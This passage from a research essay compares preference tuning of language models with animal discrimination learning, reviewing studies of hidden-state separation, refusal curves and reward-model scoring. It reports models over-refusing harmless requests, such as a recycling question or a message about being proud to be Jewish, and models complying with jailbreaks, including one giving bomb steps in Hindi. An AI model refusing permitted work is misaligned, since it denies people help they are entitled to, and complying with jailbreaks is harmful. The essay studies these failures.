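The distance is 0 when the clusters coincide and grows without limit as their overlap disappears. For two normal clusters on a line, with the same standard deviation s and centres a distance m apart, it simplifies to

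D_B = (m/s)² / 8.

D_B is the square of a quantity like d′, divided by 8. It is 0.5 for clusters 2 standard deviations apart, 2 for clusters 4 apart, and 8 for clusters 8 apart. A fourfold increase in D_B therefore only doubles the separation in standard deviations.

Like the ratio of between-class to within-class distance, D_B doesn't change when all distances are scaled equally, but it also doesn't show whether distances grew between the classes or shrank within them. It can even be above zero when two clusters have the same centre. It is about 0.38, for example, if their standard deviations are 1 and 4.

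A greater concern is that, before measuring distance, the researchers reduce each hidden state from thousands of numbers to two by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most, whether or not these are related to harm. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts are 4 apart along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, while topic and length each vary with a standard deviation of 10. The variance is 1 + 2² = 5 along the harm direction and 100 along each of the other two. PCA will therefore plot topic against length, and the two classes will lie on top of each other.

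Now suppose that tuning multiplies the harm coordinate by 5. Its variance becomes 125, so it becomes the horizontal axis, and the plot shows two clusters 4 standard deviations apart. If the published distances come from the plotted coordinates, as the description suggests, D_B would rise from about 0 to 2. But the two kinds of prompt were already 4 standard deviations apart before tuning, so the plot would make an existing distinction look new. The stretching would still be real, because harm would now account for more of the distance between prompts.

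The plots and distances cannot show a boundary effect, because that would take a graded series of requests, such as increasingly specific questions about a poison.

### Different responses, different separation

The comparison between compliance–refusal data and ordinary preference data is the closest that research on preference tuning comes to Lawrence's condition. His rats had to treat black and white differently, and a model trained on compliance–refusal data likewise has to respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Ordinary preference data depend much less on that distinction, so they serve as a rough control.

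Paper Notes gives results for two models, apparently tuned with KLDO, a method that Haldar and colleagues designed themselves. In a Qwen model, D_B was 9.19 after training on compliance–refusal data and 3.34 after training on ordinary preferences, or 8.6 and 5.2 standard deviations under the simplified formula. In a Llama 3.2 model, the corresponding D_B values were 5.75 and 4.53, or 6.8 and 6.0 standard deviations.

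The Qwen difference is large, but the Llama difference may be little more than noise. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* and its follow-up both report D_B for Qwen2.5-1.5B after tuning with DPO and BCO, and their figures differ by 1.15 for DPO and 2.41 for BCO. The gap between data types in the Llama model is only 1.22. The Llama model's behaviour changed far more than its hidden states did, with an overall robustness score of 95 after compliance–refusal training and 31 after ordinary preference training.

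The follow-up, *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), provides the measurements before tuning that a claim of acquired distinctiveness requires. The researchers tuned two Qwen2.5 base models on the compliance–refusal dataset. Some of their methods were off-policy, meaning the model learned from a fixed set of responses, and others were on-policy, meaning it learned from responses it wrote during training. In GRPO, an on-policy method, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt (four here), a reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. The researchers also tested their own versions of each approach, built on six different divergences, and a hybrid of the two approaches.

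| Tuning method | D_B, 1.5 billion parameters | D_B, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.16 | 2.48 |
| DPO (off-policy) | 2.95 | 5.77 |
| KTO (off-policy) | 4.48 | 5.99 |
| BCO (off-policy) | 9.36 | 8.53 |
| Six divergence-based methods (off-policy) | 11.61–22.11 | 8.29–17.33 |
| Six hybrids | 10.96–20.08 | 9.74–18.04 |
| Six divergence-based methods (on-policy) | 3.39–5.75 | 4.02–6.44 |
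| GRPO (on-policy) | 0.66 | 4.62 |

All the off-policy methods increased the separation, and most increased it more than on-policy training did. The exception was DPO, which separated the prompts less than all six on-policy divergence methods did in the smaller model and less than two of them did in the larger one. DPO's effect was moderate. In the larger model, it raised the separation from 2.48 to 5.77, which moved the clusters from about 4.5 to 6.8 standard deviations apart.

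The two approaches also used different training signals, so the comparison does not show that on-policy training itself separates prompts less. The off-policy methods used examples that directly paired harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with answers. The on-policy methods used a reward model trained on general judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, which may have been less consistent in favouring refusals for harmful prompts and answers for harmless ones. A base model that seldom refuses also produces few refusals for GRPO to reward. If all four responses to a harmful prompt comply with it, training can only favour the least bad of them.

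In the smaller GRPO model, separation fell to 2.3 standard deviations, from about 3.0 in the base model. Haldar, Mei and colleagues report that GRPO taught this model to refuse even safe prompts. Asked how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint, it replied that it could not give guidance that violates human rights. Refusing every prompt doesn't require distinguishing safe prompts from harmful ones, so the fall looks like acquired equivalence. However, attacks on the same model succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time in both main tests, which is hard to reconcile with refusing everything unless the scoring failed to recognize its strangely worded refusals.

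These experiments lack a control boundary, such as a test of whether tuning also increased the separation between formal and informal prompts, or between science and sport prompts. The comparison of data types partly makes up for this, at least in the Qwen model, because general effects of fine-tuning should appear with both kinds of data.

### What the base model already distinguishes

The first row of the table is the strongest evidence against a large role for tuning, because the base models' hidden states already separated harmful from harmless prompts fairly well before anyone had trained the models to refuse. If the clusters are roughly normal and equally spread, the two kinds of prompt were about 3 standard deviations apart in the smaller base model, and a boundary halfway between them would misclassify about 6 per cent of prompts. For the larger base model, the error would be a little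 over 1 per cent.

That is not very surprising, since people write about bombs and recycling in different words and for different purposes, and a model learns these patterns in pretraining. Some of the separation may also come from differences in vocabulary or length between the two sets of test prompts, which have nothing to do with harm.

*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models* supports the same view with a wider range of material, covering areas from law to cybersecurity and 16 languages besides English. It reports that a linear classifier reading one well-chosen layer can separate safe from unsafe content without any change to the model's weights. However, this is only a probe, and the result may not apply to base models, because researchers often call any released model "pretrained", even if developers have already tuned it to refuse.

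If base models already represent harm, tuning may mainly teach them what to do about it. Suppose the hidden state has one coordinate for harm and another for refusal. In the base model, harmful prompts are at (4, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Tuning links harm to refusal, which moves the harmful prompts to (4, 4). The distance between the two kinds of prompt grows from 4 to 5.7, although the model's representation of harm hasn't changed.

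*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* gives some support to this picture. It examined how hidden states shifted when safety fine-tuning taught Llama 3 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions. One dominant direction governed whether the model refused, and several smaller ones represented other features. A large part of the shift may therefore be a refusal signal, but the smaller directions mean that safety training changed other features too.

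One could test whether a model represents harm and refusal separately by looking at cases in which it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. If the two are separate, a successful jailbreak should leave the hidden state near (4, 0), because the request is still harmful, and a wrongly refused harmless question should leave it near (0, 4). If the model had only one coordinate for both, the jailbroken prompt would be represented as harmless and the refused question as harmful. It would also help to measure the hidden state while the model is still reading the request, before it begins to prepare a reply.

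The results of *f-GRPO & Beyond* suggest that models can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about equally well but differ greatly in how often they refuse the harmful ones. After DPO, the larger Qwen model separated the two kinds of prompt by nearly 7 standard deviations, but 79 per cent of the attacks in the SALAD benchmark still succeeded. One of the on-policy methods produced a similar separation (a D_B of 6.31), and only 17 per cent of those attacks succeeded. The comparison isn't clean, because the paper measured separation on different prompts from those used in the attacks, and the models may have separated the attack prompts from harmless ones less well.

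Haldar and colleagues found that, across methods, models with greater separation (a larger D_B) tended to resist attacks better. Tuning may improve how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but the refusal signal explains the result equally well, since a model with a strong refusal signal will have both a larger D_B and more refusals.

The two interpretations may also differ less than they seem to. In William James's account, a refusal linked to harmful prompts would itself make them easier to tell from harmless ones. That added separation would count as acquired distinctiveness even if the model's perception of the request stayed the same.

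Results from different layers could help distinguish a change in perception from an added response. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) looked for signals of harm and harmlessness in three instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, across eight languages. The early layers had almost none. In Qwen and Gemma the signals peaked only in the late layers, while Llama also had a few isolated peaks in the middle. We would expect late signals if a model first processes the content of a prompt and only then selects a response. However, the study examined models after tuning, so it doesn't show which layers tuning changed.

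### Does the separation follow the training data?

Comparing languages would test whether the labels cause the separation. If they do, tuning should increase it most for prompts in English, the language of most preference data, and less for languages that the data hardly cover.

Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, compared hidden states in this way. They used toxic and non-toxic sentences in nine languages, with 2,500 of each kind per language, and concentrated on English, Hindi, Chinese and German. They also used pairs of sentences with roughly the same meaning, one toxic and one rewritten to remove the toxicity. Like Haldar and colleagues, they reduced last-layer hidden states by PCA and calculated the Bhattacharyya distance. They report substantial disparities between languages with plenty of training data and languages with little. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused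 to explain how to make a bomb when asked in English, but gave detailed steps when asked in Hindi.

This broadly fits the prediction, but the design leaves other explanations open. Verma and Bharadwaj compared base models with the versions their developers released for chat or safety filtering, so any difference could also come from supervised fine-tuning or other changes the developers made. For one of the seven models, Phi-4, they had no earlier version to compare. Their toxic sentences are also not requests. An insult may be toxic without being something a model should refuse to discuss, so the boundary between what refusal training labels as acceptable and unacceptable may lie elsewhere.

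English also dominates pretraining. A base model probably understands English insults and threats better than Hindi ones, so a wider gap in English after tuning could have existed before tuning. A fair comparison would look at how much the gap grew in each language. For instance, if D_B rose from 2 to 6 in English and from 1 to 3 in Hindi, the tuned model would separate the clusters better in English, but D_B would have tripled in both languages. In standard deviations, the distance between clusters would have grown from 4.0 to 6.9 in English and from 2.8 to 4.9 in Hindi, the same proportional gain.

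*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* found that harmful prompts were much less separated from harmless ones in low-resource languages than in English, and that the size of this shortfall was strongly correlated with how often attacks succeeded. It then used the shortfall for each example as a training signal for two tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and attack success in low-resource languages fell to nearly zero. This result supports the view that separation matters for refusal better than a correlation does, although the training may have improved refusals in other ways too. It doesn't show that the original English tuning created the English separation.

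*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) seems to contradict the prediction. It found that DPO training against toxicity, using only English data, also made models less toxic in other languages. The proposed reason is that some neurons respond to toxic content in any language, so training that suppresses them in English also suppresses them in other languages. The effect carried over better to languages whose sentences the model could more easily match with their English translations.

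The conflict is less serious than it looks, partly because the 2024 study covered only languages with a high or moderate amount of data and measured how toxic the models' own writing was, not whether they refused requests. Acquired distinctiveness also doesn't predict that the effect is limited to the training data. The students in Folstein and colleagues' experiment got better at telling apart Greebles they had never seen in training. A separation learned in English should spread to other languages to the extent that the model already represents their sentences like English ones. That would explain both the good transfer to well-covered languages and the failures in poorly covered ones. To test this directly, researchers could tune one copy of a base model on English refusals and another on Hindi refusals, then compare how much the separation grew in each language.

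### Changes that chosen and rejected responses share

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how similar a policy's hidden states were for pairs of responses. The hidden states were more similar on average when the two responses had the same preference label than when their labels differed, and this difference grew steadily in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar hidden states also received more similar scores from a reward model.

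Acquired distinctiveness would produce this pattern, but so could a difference that existed before preference training. The comparison is between labels and between layers, with no baseline from before that training. People tend to prefer responses that are complete, relevant and well organized, and a base model presumably represents these qualities too. Two good answers might therefore have similar hidden states even in a model that was never trained on preferences.

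Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, did compare models before and after preference training, and found that much of the change was the same for chosen and rejected responses. For each token of a response, they took the trained model's final hidden state and subtracted the original model's. They then split this change into two parts:

change in hidden state = b + r,

where b is the average change over all tokens and responses, and r is whatever is left for the particular token. They call b the common-mode offset. In the runs they examined, the average change for an individual response pointed in almost the same direction as the overall average, with median cosine similarities above 0.97. The cosine similarity between the offsets for chosen and rejected responses ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

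The training loss does little to prevent such a shift because it depends only on the difference between two scores. If chosen and rejected responses score −20 and −24, the difference is 4, and it is still 4 if both scores fall by 30. In four runs, adding the offset to the original model lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 units per token, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7.

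Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to rank descriptions of driving decisions by how dangerous their results would be. The model picked the best response from new lists 99.5 per cent of the time, but when asked to write, it produced little except the meaningless fragment "textt", repeated. The offset had raised the probability of that token above all others. Adding the same offset to the original model caused the same collapse, while random offsets of the same length did not. With this training loss, 14 of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way.

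Ordinary DPO was much safer. The model still wrote normally afterward, and the offset had a length of 14, compared with 84 in a collapsing run on the same data. The main difference is how far each loss pushes the two responses' scores apart. A logistic loss has almost stopped pushing once β times the score difference reaches about 5. The loss that caused the collapse averages the score over tokens and used a β of 0.12, so it keeps pushing until the gap is about 5 / 0.12 = 42 units per token. DPO adds up the score over the whole response, so with a β of 0.1 and an average response of 182 tokens, it almost stops pushing at a gap of 5 / (0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 units per token.

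Supervised fine-tuning without any ranking also produced an offset, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between its effects on chosen and rejected responses. Much of what preference training does to hidden states may therefore be a general effect of fine-tuning, unrelated to the distinction between good and bad responses.

Shared shifts also distort angles, as in the example of the four squares, and can either widen or narrow them. For instance, moving two hidden states from (10, 2) and (10, −2) to (4, 2) and (4, −2) widens the angle between them from about 23 to 53 degrees but leaves the distance at 4. A shift like this could partly explain Puri and Prakash's finding that DPO widened the angle between sound and harmful advice.

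Chosen and rejected responses can still move apart despite a large shared shift. Two shifts of length 100 differ by about 9 if their cosine similarity is 0.996, and by about 58 if it is 0.83. That could be a substantial change, depending on how far apart the responses were to begin with. The shared part of the shift barely affected the gap in scores, so these models' ability to rank responses so well must come mostly from the part that chosen and rejected responses did not share.

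## What behaviour should we expect from preference-trained models if the analogy holds?

Tuning on refusals usually moves harmful and harmless prompts apart inside a model. If preference training works like Lawrence's training, it should also change how the model answers. The model should switch abruptly from answering to refusing as requests become riskier. It should also refuse harmless requests that resemble refused ones, lose distinctions that its training labels didn't mark, and draw the line between answering and refusing where its annotators drew it. There is good evidence that models refuse harmless look-alikes. Some models switch abruptly and others don't, most of the evidence is against models losing unmarked distinctions, and researchers have barely tested whether the line follows the annotators' judgments.

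### Ten requests about locks

Suppose a researcher writes ten requests about locks, from how a pin lock works (request 1) to how to get into a neighbour's house tonight (request 10). In the training data, the label changes from "answer" to "refuse" between requests 5 and 6. Before tuning, each step up the series raises the log-odds of a refusal by 0.5.

Tuning could leave these steps alone. It could stretch the whole dimension of risk, say by tripling every step to 1.5. Or it could sharpen only the boundary, say by raising the step from 5 to 6 to 4.5 and leaving the others at 0.5. The model would then refuse each request this often:

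| Request | No change | Stretching | Sharpened boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 22% | 2% | 4% |
| 4 | 32% | 10% | 6% |
| 5 | 44% | 32% | 10% |
| 6 | 56% | 68% | 90% |
| 7 | 68% | 90% | 94% |
| 8 | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 9 | 85% | 99.5% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 99% |

The stretched model takes three steps to go from 10 to 90 per cent, while the sharpened one takes a single step. Stretching also makes the percentage curve steepest at the boundary, so a graph of the percentages could mislead. The log-odds show the difference more clearly, because stretching keeps all the steps equal while sharpening makes one larger than the others. Equal steps after tuning would therefore be evidence against a boundary effect, and if they were also no larger than before, that would be evidence against stretching too.

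Even a clear result would not show where in the model the change occurred. If the output layer gave risk three times as much weight, the model would match the "stretching" column without any change in its hidden states.

### Does refusal switch on abruptly?

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests at five levels of harm. The models refused 0.3 per cent of "borderline" requests and 57 per cent of "likely harmful" ones, a jump of about 6 in log-odds. The five levels may not be evenly spaced, so this jump doesn't by itself show that refusal rises abruptly as harm increases.

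Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, and takes this as a sign of sharp transitions. However, each request came in only three wordings. If a model answers each wording once, it can refuse a request only 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent of the time, so no request would fall between 40 and 60 per cent even if refusal rose gradually.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, controlled the requests more carefully. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within a set the task stayed the same, but the target changed from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. They put every request to 19 models five times. These are the refusal rates for five of them:

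| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Most dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The log-odds of Grok refusing rise by 3.6 at the first step and 1.3 at the second, which could reflect a boundary near the first step. GPT-5.4 Mini's rise by 1.4 at both steps, as we would expect from stretching. Kimi refuses nearly everything, and several models not shown here refuse almost nothing. Preference training clearly doesn't produce one typical curve, though three levels are too few to establish the shape of any model's curve.

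Refusal rates can also exaggerate how abruptly behaviour changes. Half of the 18 leading models in the study often helped with the most dangerous requests but added caveats or left parts out. If researchers count only outright refusals, a model whose responses gradually become more guarded may seem to change abruptly.

Some of the abruptness may come from a separate filter that blocks requests, in which case the curve would show the filter's behaviour rather than the model's. Nearly all of the Claude models' refusals (99.8 per cent) cited safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues think a small set of standard refusals is more likely than case-by-case reasoning.

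A model can also refuse unsafe prompts more often than safe ones before tuning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the base model Olmo-3-7B refused 56 per cent of unsafe prompts and 5.5 per cent of similar safe ones, presumably because its training text contained examples of refusals. But tuning seems to build something new. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared the directions in hidden states that separate refused from answered requests in the base and tuned versions of the same model, and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155.

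### Harmless requests that look harmful

The analogy predicts excessive refusal only if we also assume that the model has learned to rely on the wrong features, which may happen when the training data contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A sharp boundary in the right place would help the model tell the two apart. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the harmless example "How to kill a python process", which shares wording with violent requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes excessive refusal as a region of refusal that extends past the intended line, and locates that line with pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same political topic.

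If models refuse harmless requests because these resemble requests they were trained to refuse, they should refuse less often as the resemblance decreases. A refusal rate that stayed the same at every degree of resemblance would count against this prediction.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by removing the harmful part of requests used in refusal training. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then rewrote the harmless versions to be less and less similar, ending in this case with a request about how to obtain documents safely in an office. Their model was a Llama 3 variant altered to stop it refusing. After refusal training, its refusal rate rose from 4 to 71 per cent for the closest versions and from 2 to 45 per cent for the most distant.

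This is the best evidence for the prediction because it includes measurements before training and a graded series. But the training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to training on preference pairs. The harmless prompts that a second model refused also had hidden states closer to those of the rewritten requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) also places wrongly refused prompts near the border of the harmful region, but it selected some of the prompts for being close to that border.

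The main rival explanation is that training makes a model more likely to refuse any request. When Xue and colleagues mixed the refusals with about 22,000 ordinary instructions and answers, the Llama 3 model refused 96 per cent of school maths problems, even though these don't resemble harmful requests. It may have learned to tell the two datasets apart by style. They then replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and refusals of maths problems fell to 1 per cent. Refusals on a hard test of similar harmless requests fell from nearly 100 to 59 per cent, while successful attacks on one benchmark rose from 1.4 to 8 per cent. A few examples close to the boundary therefore prevented far more needless refusals than thousands of unrelated ones, as one would expect if models learn most from similar items with different labels.

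Other work suggests that a model's threshold for refusing can move without any change in what it recognizes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pushing hidden states along directions linked to refusal made models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with access to tools still held substantial information about harm but applied a different threshold for refusal. In the perception experiments, this corresponds to a change in how readily participants answer "different", which d′ is meant to exclude.

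Models can also be safe without refusing harmless prompts excessively. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 tuned models with public weights. The share of harmless prompts they refused ranged from 0.26 to 40.7 per cent and had almost no correlation with how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B wrongly refused only 0.8 per cent of harmless prompts and complied with only 0.16 per cent of harmful ones. In models that refused too much, a single word could trigger a refusal. For example, Llama-3-8B rejected a message from someone who was simply proud to be Jewish.

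Newer models rarely refuse the harmless prompts in the classic tests of excessive refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found this after putting 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six commercial models in August 2026. Developers may have trained on similar prompts, which would be a practical version of what worked for Xue and colleagues. Filters also complicate refusal counts, and Jordan separately logged the requests that a provider's classifier had blocked.

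### Distinctions that the labels never rewarded

Refusal training teaches a model to respond the same way to requests for help with shoplifting and with a bomb. Acquired equivalence should make the model's representations of the two requests more alike, so a tuned model should be worse at ranking refused requests by severity. Its representations of acceptable answers should likewise differ less by quality. The prediction fails if tuning doesn't shrink these differences relative to the variation around them.

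Most of the evidence suggests that the information survives. Reblitz-Richardson probed Olmo-3 at 25 stages of training and could tell moral from neutral text with 100 per cent accuracy at every one. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the relevant directions by about 40 degrees, and preference training did not rotate them further. However, a probe can score perfectly even if the difference it detects has shrunk somewhat. Telling moral from neutral text is also much easier than ranking harmful requests by severity.

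*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) comes closer by looking only at harmful prompts. A simple classifier could identify ten categories of harm, such as harassment and self-harm, from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Given one prompt from a category and one from outside it, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 97 per cent of the time across the ten categories. But the categories differ in vocabulary as well as type of harm, and there was no measurement before tuning, so we can't tell whether they had become less distinct.

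A model may retain a distinction without using it to decide whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by swapping parts of the hidden state between matched requests. Swapping only the directions that carried moral content produced 66 per cent of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgments, but only 24 per cent of its effect on refusal. Refusal seemed to depend mostly on a narrower signal of harm. The test used only 42 pairs of requests, and in a Llama model refusal depended on moral content about as much as judgment did. Still, the result offers a plausible rival explanation for a model that treats all refused requests alike, which is that it represents the differences between them but doesn't use them. The image classifier trained on merged labels is consistent with this explanation, since the original classes remained readable.

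For accepted answers, the prediction seems to fail in the opposite direction. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, found that popular reward models give very different scores to equally good answers. When scoring answers to a question that asked for a 2019 Wimbledon winner, one model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both had won titles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who had not. Viswanathan and colleagues also prove that a reward model can score every good answer above every bad one and still give different scores to answers of equal quality.

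The form of the training data probably explains this. Pairwise comparisons never label two answers as equally good, because one is always chosen and the other rejected. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a training method that treated "Color cinematography" as better than "Color motion-picture photography" and so pushed their scores apart, although both answers were correct and meant the same thing. If the analogy holds, we should therefore be much more confident of finding acquired equivalence among refused requests, which share an outcome, than among good answers.

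Reward models may still be poor at ranking the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that errors among high-scoring answers cause most of the damage when a policy trains hard against a reward model, because training increasingly favours whatever scores highest. These errors would be consistent with the reward model losing fine distinctions, but they would also appear if it had seen too few comparisons between excellent answers to learn them.

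### A boundary drawn by annotators

Lawrence's rats learned whatever distinction he rewarded, and a preference-trained model should likewise follow its labels even where they are wrong. For example, the reward models trained on reversed labels came to prefer harmful medical advice.

Disagreement among annotators can split the single boundary into two smaller steps with a plateau between them. Suppose half the annotators would refuse the lock requests from number 4 upwards and the other half only from number 8. Pooled labels then favour refusal 0 per cent of the time for requests 1 to 3, 50 per cent for requests 4 to 7, and 100 per cent for the rest. If 70 per cent of annotators would refuse from number 4 and the developer keeps only the majority label, the boundary stays sharp but moves to 4.

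To test this, researchers could tune a separate copy of a model on each group's labels and a third on the pooled labels. If all three copies switched to refusal at the same request, the prediction would be wrong. None of the studies discussed here ran this test, so the evidence is indirect.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives a mathematical reason to expect trouble from pooled labels. It splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts:

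avoidable loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single set of scores can fit. Suppose that preferences among three responses form a loop, as in the earlier example, and that people favour the winner of each comparison by two to one. The best possible scores are all equal, and they leave an avoidable loss of about 0.057 per comparison. All of this is embedding loss if the model can't tell the responses apart, and all of it becomes agreement cost if the model represents them perfectly, so telling the responses apart more clearly doesn't help the model rank them here.

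In tests on synthetic preferences and on people's ratings of jokes and types of sushi, more detailed representations reduced the first loss and raised the second. The total was often lowest at a middle level of detail. A scoring layer can always ignore extra detail, so more detail can't make the best achievable total worse. The rise beyond that level therefore probably reflects imperfect fitting. The experiments also used ready-made text representations and did not tune a policy, so they don't show that disagreement blurs a model's refusals.

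Choices also carry little information about how strongly people feel. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers an answer by 4 points chooses it 98.2 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers it by 8 points chooses it 99.97 per cent. Doubling the strength of a minority's view would therefore hardly change the pooled labels or the boundary learned from them.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves a related result about learning a new person's preferences from examples in the prompt. Its model can remain wrong even after unlimited comparisons, because it applies one fixed linear rule to a summary that compresses strong preferences. Adding the person's response times fixes this, since people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. The proof covers only a model with a single simplified attention layer, although the paper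 calls adaptation from choices alone impossible even for expressive models. With unlimited noisy choices, ordinary logistic regression could recover the preferences. The narrower practical lesson is that choices locate the boundary much better than they measure an answer's distance from it.

Differences between commercial models fit the prediction loosely. Weidener and colleagues found that models given identical requests had overall refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent, so these rates can't all reflect the true level of risk. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal patterns vary less within a family of models than between families, which suggests that developers' training choices matter. But developers also write policies and set thresholds and filters, so the differences may not come from annotators.

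### Lawrence's test for a language model

The closest counterpart of Lawrence's experiment would test whether a preference-tuned model learns a new task faster when the task depends on a feature that was rewarded in preference tuning. Researchers could tune one copy of a base model on pairs that favour the politer response, and another on pairs that favour the more technical response. They would then teach both copies to answer "blue" to polite messages and "green" to rude ones, and count the examples each copy needs to reach 90 per cent accuracy. A second task would use the same two words for technical and non-technical messages.

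Lawrence changed the rats' responses so that old habits wouldn't help them, and the new answers serve the same purpose here. A habit of writing politely doesn't help a model choose between "blue" and "green". If the analogy holds, the first copy should learn the politeness task faster and the second copy the technical one. Both tasks are necessary because a general change of scale could speed up all learning. With plain gradient descent, doubling a feature's scale makes a new output layer learn from it four times as fast, whether or not the other features have doubled too.

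None of the studies of preference-tuned models discussed here ran this test. Huo and colleagues came closest when they found that a new classifier could read harmlessness more accurately from a reward model than from a comparable language model. But they measured final accuracy, not the speed of learning, and had no second group trained on a different preference.

The test would work best with a fairly subtle dimension, since a base model might learn to recognize rudeness from a handful of examples, leaving no room for a preference-trained model to do better. Running the test twice would also help, once training the whole model and once training only a new output layer. Any advantage with the hidden layers frozen would have to come from the representations that preference training produced.
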